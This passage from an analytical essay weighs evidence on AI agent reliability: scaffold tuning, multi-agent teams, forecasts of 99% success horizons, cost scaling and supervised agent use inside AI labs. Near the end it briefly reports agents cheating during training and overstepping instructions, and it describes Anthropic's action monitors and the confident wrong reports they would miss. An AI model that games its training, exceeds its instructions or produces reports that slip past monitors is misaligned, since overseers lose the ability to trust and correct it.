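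These are large differences for a single model. But Haiku 4.5 in its best scaffold did far worse than Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Opus's lowest-scoring listed scaffold. The scores may exaggerate how much the tuned scaffolds would help on new work, because Lee and colleagues searched for scaffolds on the same 89 tasks they used for the final score, and other teams also tune their scaffolds to this benchmark. With Opus 4.6, Lee and colleagues' scaffold leads Terminus-KIRA by only one or two tasks.

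Their mathematics test was stricter. They tuned a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems, then tested it on new problems with five models, four of which had not been used in the tuning. The average score rose from 34.1% to 38.8%.

A tuned scaffold might make an agent succeed more often at tasks it could already do, or it might let the agent do new ones. Kim, Seo and colleagues tested this in *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) by running agents up to 128 times on each task. In one test, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, predicted the criminal charges in 100 legal cases. Tuning the scaffold raised its single-attempt success rate by 25 points, but the number of cases it got right at least once in 64 attempts rose only from 53 to 56.

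Kim, Seo and colleagues treat this as a limitation because they want to extend what agents can do, but it is mostly good news for someone who needs a dependable agent. The model could solve 49 of these cases occasionally with the original scaffold. It could still solve them with the new one, and its average success rate on them rose by about 43 percentage points. This is some of the best evidence that a scaffold can make an agent more consistent.

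Tuning the scaffold can also make new tasks possible when it changes what information the agent finds. One question required information about the film producer George Litto. With the original scaffold, the agent repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. With the tuned scaffold, the agent searched for what it had learned from the first search. It found the page in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

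The gains were weaker on hard questions. Counting a question as solved if the model got it right at least once, Qwen3-8B solved fewer of the hardest questions in that test with every tuned scaffold than the larger Qwen3-32B did with the original one. Tuning specifically on hard questions made the model succeed more often but did not increase the number of different questions it could solve.

The scaffold tuned for legal cases also did badly on some other work. It allowed several answers at once, because a case can involve several charges, and it still did so when sorting bank customers' questions, where only one answer was correct. Tuning also takes computing power, and *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should compare it with using the same amount of computing power for extra attempts.

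### One agent or several?

Several agents working together do better than one when the work splits into independent parts, and worse when each step depends on the last. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, giving each the same total number of steps.

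| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | up by over half |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | down by about a third |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | down by about a tenth |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

The last column gives a relative change where Kim, Gu and colleagues don't give the team's average score in the main results.

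In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third estimated the effect on the business. A coordinating agent then combined their findings. Crafting an object in the video game Minecraft takes only a few steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the object. The agent teams assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the stock, then used much of their budget on messages.

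Averaged over all six tests, teams did about as well as single agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. But in their own averages, the best teams beat a single agent that succeeded 63% of the time on office tasks, and teams with a coordinator did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, even though the single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. The results for software repair and command-line work are especially uncertain because each test had only 20 tasks.

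The researchers also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. This measure is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. Independent teams failed at 63% of tasks and single agents at 53%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. Error amplification did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

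The equal budgets make this a fair test of organisation, but people often use a team in order to apply more computing power. In projects such as Carlini's compiler, adding agents did this and got more work done in the same time. The study doesn't show whether a team with a much larger budget would do better than one agent.

### The results side by side

| Task | Model | Change of scaffold | Effect | What the researchers measured |
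|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks (METR) | Opus 4.5 | ReAct to Claude Code | No clear change | Average success |
| Software tasks (METR) | GPT-5 | Triframe to Codex | No clear change | Average success |
| Hard software repairs (Liu and Han) | Opus 5.5 | Three scaffolds compared | 81% to 84% | Average success, plus changes between reruns |
| Tasks over 30 minutes (Khanal and colleagues) | Kimi K2.5 | Added a notepad | 0.85 to 0.71 | Average partial credit |
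| General questions (Starace) | Opus 4.7 | Three scaffolds compared | 14 to 28 points | Average success |
| Office and software work (Yao, Tan and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Seven scaffolds compared | 9 points | Full completion, one run each |
| Command-line tasks (Lee and colleagues) | Opus 4.6 | Claude Code to a tuned scaffold | 58% to 76% | Average success |
| Legal cases (Kim, Seo and colleagues) | GPT-OSS-20B | Tuned the scaffold | Up 25 points | Average success, and any success in 64 attempts |
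| Financial analysis (Kim, Gu and colleagues) | Average of nine | One agent to a coordinated team | 35% to 63% | Average success |
| Minecraft crafting (Kim, Gu and colleagues) | Average of nine | One agent to independent agents | 57% to 17% | Average success |

None of these effects is measured as a change in pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. A scaffold could raise the average by making an agent more consistent or by letting it solve a few more tasks every time, and most of these results can't show which happened.

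### Do better models make scaffolds unnecessary?

Some developers expect each new model to make much of last year's scaffold unnecessary. Anthropic's experience supports this, since the company removed session resets and the division into stages once newer models could manage without them. Liu and Han also tested Claude Code without its file-editing tools, without its command line, and in a version from a year earlier. In each case, Claude Opus 5's score on the 45 hardest repairs stayed within one task of its usual result. They cite a study that tested the same model with 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold. The model's score did not improve significantly, although the amount of text used nearly doubled.

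In *Harness-Bench*, stronger models' average scores tended to vary less across scaffolds. The correlation between a model's average score and the spread of its scores across scaffolds was −0.76.

The opposing view is that a better model can make more use of a good scaffold. Starace predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 gained more from the elaborate scaffolds than Anthropic's two smaller models did, at least when the faulty runs are excluded. On Terminal-Bench 2, moving from Claude Code to the scaffold found by Meta-Harness raised Opus 4.6's score by 18 points and Haiku 4.5's by 10. Lee and colleagues also think this kind of automatic search for scaffolds became practical only in early 2026, when coding agents became good enough to do it.

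Both views are probably right about different parts of a scaffold. A reminder to keep working makes up for a weakness in the model and loses its value when the weakness goes away. A proof checker or a set of tests gives the agent information about its work that it can't get by thinking harder, so it should stay useful for longer. Most of the features that Liu and Han removed were conveniences, and the model could still read and change the code in other ways.

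Liu and Han also cite research in which models trained on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when used with another. A model that seems to no longer need its scaffold may therefore have learned to depend on it.

Someone using an older or smaller model is likely to gain more from changing the model than from changing the scaffold. Someone who already has the best model can only improve the scaffold, and switching to a different ready-made one may not help much. Yao, Tan and colleagues picked the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks, then tested those choices on other tasks. The share of tasks that agents fully completed was about 2.6 percentage points higher than when every model used the same scaffold.

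## Will the gains converge on dependable general performance?

Agents will probably become dependable at some kinds of work long before others. If past trends continue, they could succeed at 99% of self-contained, one-hour software tasks between 2027 and 2031. There is much less evidence on other kinds of work. In one broad test of office tasks, failures fell so slowly that 99% success would be more than a decade away.

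### Three possible outcomes

Progress could turn out in three ways that future tests could tell apart:

- A fixed lag: the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, so tasks that agents complete half the time today become dependable after a set delay.
- An error floor: agents keep failing a small share of runs, however short the task, so their success rate never passes a ceiling such as 99.5%.
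- Uneven progress: some kinds of work become dependable while others stay far behind.

Researchers could test this by giving every new model the same large set of one-hour tasks. If the lag were fixed and the hazard constant (meaning the chance of failure stays the same throughout a task), the failure rate would roughly halve each time the 50% horizon doubled. If there were an error floor, the failure rate would stop falling, and agents would eventually fail five-minute tasks nearly as often as one-hour tasks. If progress were uneven, the failure rate might keep falling for software repairs but hardly change for design work. These outcomes could also occur together, since a floor might exist in only one kind of work.

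Results at 50% and 80% success can't rule out a floor, meaning a failure rate that remains however short the task is. A floor of 0.5% would shorten the 80% horizon by only about 2%, which is far too little to notice. Failures on very easy tasks would be an early sign of a floor, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed some of METR's tasks that take a person under 15 minutes. Repeating those tasks many times would help to explain why, because an agent would fail a broken task every time, whereas random errors would fall on different tasks in different runs.

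### How far does 99% trail 50%?

The lag is the time between agents reaching a 50% success rate on tasks of a certain length and reaching a higher rate, q, on tasks of the same length. With a constant hazard, the number of doublings this takes is:

log₂(ln(0.5) / ln(q))

For 99%, the fraction in brackets is 69, and growing 69-fold takes 6.1 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, as it has on average since 2019, the lag is 43 months. If it doubles every 4.3 months, as METR found for models released since 2023, the lag is 26 months.

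The table compares this with the two other curves that fit METR's data about equally well. It also includes the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026.

| Curve | Doublings from 50% to 99% | Lag at 7 months | Lag at 4.3 months | Lag at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6.1 | 43 months | 26 months | 22 months |
| Logistic, b = 0.83 | 8.0 | 56 months | 34 months | 29 months |
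| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 10.2 | 71 months | 44 months | 37 months |

The best agents reached a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks in about March 2025. From that date, they would reach 99% in early 2027 in the most favourable case here and in early 2031 in the least favourable. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve, which gives the longest lag, because it seemed more plausible to him before he saw the data. But he calls horizons at 99% "deeply uncertain".

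The 99% horizon may also grow in jumps. If the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two-minute and 30-minute tasks also exists at high success rates, the 99% horizon could stay below two minutes for a long time and then quickly reach 30 minutes.

The curves can be tested on today's best agents. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it should fail 1.7% of one-hour tasks under a constant hazard, 4.5% under the logistic curve and 7.3% under the Weibull. A thousand varied one-hour tasks would be enough to distinguish these predictions, although paying people to time them would be expensive.

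### Do the trends run in parallel?

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to trail the 50% horizon by a roughly fixed lag, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. In this view, agents will eventually be able to complete nearly every time the tasks they now complete only sometimes, without any special work on reliability.

This is a reasonable reading of the data, but the data stop well short of 99% reliability. If the hazard is constant, going from 50% to 80% takes only 1.6 of the 6.1 doublings needed to reach 99%. The remaining three-quarters is extrapolation, and any floor on the failure rate would appear there.

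Everyday work provides a separate check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for research tasks that its staff delegated to agents and that the agents finished without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the same period, so some of the improvement could come from staff choosing better tasks to delegate.

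Naam, however, concludes from OpenAI's data that the horizon at 80% success on the company's everyday work grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If so, agents are getting better at long tasks much faster than they are becoming dependable on short ones.

Impossible requests could help explain why the 80% horizon is so short. They don't explain why it grows slowly, because the 80% horizon would still double whenever the agents' horizon on the other requests doubled. The slow growth might instead come from staff delegating messier work as agents improved, which would hold down the measured success rate. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to settle the matter, but METR's case would be much stronger if the two horizons also grew together on work like this.

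### Does reliability need separate work?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the Princeton tests, expect reliability to hold back the use of agents unless developers work on it directly. They base this on their finding that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. With Rabanser, they suggest that this gap may be one reason agents have affected the economy only gradually while doing so well on benchmarks.

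Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they could be wrong, because their measures involve some subjective choices and progress in reliability might seem slow only by comparison with accuracy. If their reliability scores kept rising in a straight line, they would reach 100% in about three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much work as going from 90% to 99%.

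METR's view implies the same thing. With a constant hazard, each additional nine of reliability takes about 3.3 more doublings, which is 23 months at the seven-month pace and 14 months at the 4.3-month pace. At the faster pace, agents would reach 99.9% on one-hour tasks about 41 months after reaching 50%, and 99.999% after about 69 months. For software tasks like METR's, those dates would be 2028 and the end of 2030. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that agents based on language models are on track for such success rates. The two groups agree that each nine may require the same amount of improvement, but they disagree about whether general progress will keep adding nines.

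Some recent progress on dependable behaviour seems to have come from working on it directly. For example, OpenAI penalised cheating during training, and GPT-6 Astra oversteps its instructions much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Rabanser and colleagues suggest other targeted changes. An agent could, for instance, explore several strategies during development but follow one fixed plan once a customer is using it, which would make it more consistent without making it more intelligent.

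Their claim about adoption is harder to defend in general. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily even though the agents fail more than half of the longer tasks. This is presumably because the researchers can check the results and throw away the bad ones. The claim is stronger for work that is slow to check or impossible to undo.

### Can agents learn on the job?

A new employee who gets an invoice wrong can learn from the mistake and get the next one right. An agent usually can't learn this way, because its language model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, stay fixed after release. The agent can write itself a note, but it has to find the note and apply it correctly the next time. Without some form of learning, an agent that fails two of its ten regular tasks will keep failing them until somebody changes the model or the scaffold.

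In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Javed argue that no amount of training in advance can fix this. They think an agent's picture of the world will always be approximate, because the world is so much more complex than the agent, so the agent must keep correcting that picture from experience. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting, where learning something new erases something old, "totally curable". They have founded a company to build agents that keep learning, so they have a stake in this view.

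GPT-6 Astra's results weaken the argument somewhat. The model learned quickly within one session on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that an agent has to work out as it plays. It scored 99.9% and used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI has also given Codex a way to keep notes across context windows and search earlier ones, so Astra can look up a lesson from hours before. Neither the scores nor the notes feature shows that an agent would be better at a particular company's work after six months there.

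The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that this inability to learn makes AI less productive than its test scores suggest. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But in November, he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

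Mathematics was the main reason for the change. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 an OpenAI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research suits agents even better, because AI companies mainly want any method that measurably improves a model, while mathematicians want new theories and deeper understanding. An agent could make a lot of progress in AI research by trying thousands of ideas and combining results from distant fields.

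In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects uneven progress first and general ability later. Patel has not concluded that today's agents are dependable, still objects that they can't learn as people do, and describes GPT-6 as a narrow system that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit Patel's videos. However, Patel predicts that agents that excel at AI research will build successors that can learn as people do.

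Cindy Wu disputed that link, arguing that somebody first has to turn a vague goal into a measure that agents can't game, and that this is most of the work. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters a new video game. Those measures would reward general ability, but a company could improve its model on both and still not know whether its agent would notice a misleading invoice.

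Ord has similarly said that there is very little evidence of AI systems asking powerful questions or finding new fields in mathematics. Patel replies that the systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

METR's newest tests include an AI research task that needs this kind of judgement. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But METR rated designs by recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for those by models a year earlier. These abilities are evidently improving too, though one such rating is a much weaker basis for a forecast than years of time-horizon measurements.

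Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a slower path. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. But Erdil also expects rapid progress in 2027, including AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Full automation could therefore take a long time even if AI improves very quickly at particular tasks.

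### Does cost rise faster than length?

Ord has asked whether the cost of an agent's work rises as fast as the length of the tasks it can do. If a task twice as long costs an agent's user twice as much, the agent remains as good value compared with a person, whose wages for the task also double. If it costs four times as much, agents may be able to do long tasks but be too expensive to be worth using for them.

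Failed attempts alone can make costs rise that quickly. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard, its owner reruns each task until a perfect checker accepts the result, and each attempt's cost is proportional to the task's length. A task of length t then takes 2^(t/h) attempts on average, where h is the agent's 50% horizon. A task at the horizon takes two attempts on average, and a task twice as long takes four. Each attempt at the longer task also costs twice as much, so completing it costs four times as much on average.

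Splitting a long task makes it much cheaper when a checker can test each part separately. If one attempt at a horizon-length task costs $1, a task four times as long would take 16 attempts on average at $4 each, or $64. Split into four parts that can be tested separately, the same task would take two attempts per part on average, or $8 in total. Long tasks are therefore most likely to be affordable in the kinds of work where a checker already makes agents dependable.

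Patel cites OpenAI figures showing that the tenth of its researchers who used agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. In October the median was $2,400 per researcher per day at list prices. Several agents ran at once, for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, so running one agent for an hour cost very roughly $50. This is comparable to a skilled person's pay, but a successful agent often does several hours of human work in an hour.

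These sums aren't enough to answer Ord's question, because researchers also gave agents more to do. Agents can need less time as models improve. On one set of computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored higher. Answering Ord's question would require measuring the cost per successful task at each task length, including the cost of failed attempts.

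### How uneven is progress?

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons grew exponentially in most of the fields it covered, but from very different starting points. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning problems. At seven months per doubling, a gap that size would take about three to four years to close.

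Agents have since become much better at using computers. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether they can carry out long tasks in ordinary desktop programs. On a part of the benchmark that works without internet access, Astra scores 72.6%, Claude Opus 5 70.2% and Sol 65.7%. These scores include partial credit, so Astra's score does not mean that it completes 72.6% of the tasks. An agent that fills in a form correctly except for the bank account number could earn most of the marks, even though the form would be useless.

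OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol shows how unevenly one new model can improve:

| Work | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how compiled software functions (SRE-Bench) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Data science (OpenAI's own tasks) | 30.5% | 40.9% |
| Design (OpenAI's own tasks) | 47.4% | 50.0% |
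| Life-science research (LifeSciBench) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

The share of marks that agents missed fell by almost three-quarters on the first test and by about 1% on the last. Part of the difference may come from the tests, since mistakes in an answer key can limit any model's score. One change of model is also not enough to establish a trend in any of these fields.

The software test also shows that models can do tasks before they can do them consistently. Astra solved 99.2% of its tasks at least once in four attempts but failed 12% of single attempts, so nearly all its failures were on tasks it could do. Sol failed all four attempts on 31% of the tasks. Most of its failures were on these tasks, which it perhaps couldn't do. We would expect this pattern partway through a fixed lag between capability and consistency.

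Agents' performance varies as much within a single company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a model's training, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. A buyer who knew only that agents were "good at AI research" would therefore have little idea how well they would do on a given task.

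*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of office work, gives the strongest reason to doubt that one lag applies everywhere. Workers graded language models' answers to tasks from their own occupations. An answer passed if it scored at least 7 on a scale where 4 to 6 means useful after editing and 8 means as good as an average worker's. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27. At that rate, a model that passes 60% of one-hour tasks would pass 53% of ten-hour tasks, compared with 19% on METR's curve with b at 0.8.

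If success falls only slightly as tasks get longer, that helps on long tasks, but it also means that extending the horizon hardly reduces failures on short ones. The length of task that models could handle at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months between mid-2024 and autumn 2025, about as fast as in METR's tests. Yet the average failure rate took between 2.4 and 3.2 years to halve. At that pace, going from 50% failure to 1% would take 5.6 halvings, or roughly 14 to 18 years.

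The study covers pre-2026 models that gave single written answers and couldn't test and repair their work, so current agents may improve faster. Workers also disagree about what is good enough, so some failures would remain with any model. But the result shows that a fast-growing horizon doesn't guarantee a short lag. The lag also depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, which can differ several-fold between kinds of work.

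### What supervised use shows

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track how much AI companies rely on their own models. It estimates that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic reached the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. At the second-highest level, the AI does most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. At the highest level, it works with no person involved, and none of the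 measured work had reached that level.

The rise from 1% to 26% probably exaggerates how suddenly Claude improved. A task counts only once Claude does most of it, so a modest improvement across many tasks can move a lot of them past that threshold within a few months. Claude also did the rating, and a model's ratings may reflect its maker's view of how much it contributed. Still, more than 90% of the work had reached at least the level of collaboration, so Claude clearly does a large amount of work there.

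The 26% estimate is good evidence that Claude can do most of the work on many research tasks and that Anthropic's staff find it worthwhile to let it, but weak evidence about what would happen if they stopped checking its work. If Claude got one task in five wrong and a supervisor corrected every mistake, Claude would still have led all of those tasks, so the estimate could be the same whether Claude is right 80% of the time or 99.9% of the time.

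OpenAI describes a similar arrangement in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, also meant to work under supervision.

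Anthropic's monitoring data come a little closer to measuring unattended behaviour. Automatic systems check agents' actions before they happen, and in August they blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. Other systems flag about 100,000 records a week, and people review the 50 or so most serious. But these systems screen for dangerous actions, so they would not be expected to flag an agent that misreads an experiment and writes a confident report that is wrong but harmless.

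A company could use its existing work to measure how dependably agents work unattended. It could pick several hundred delegated tasks at random, let agents finish them without help in a copy of its systems, and have people grade the results. If agents completed 300 tasks in a row correctly, the company could be 95% confident that they fail on less than 1% of such work.
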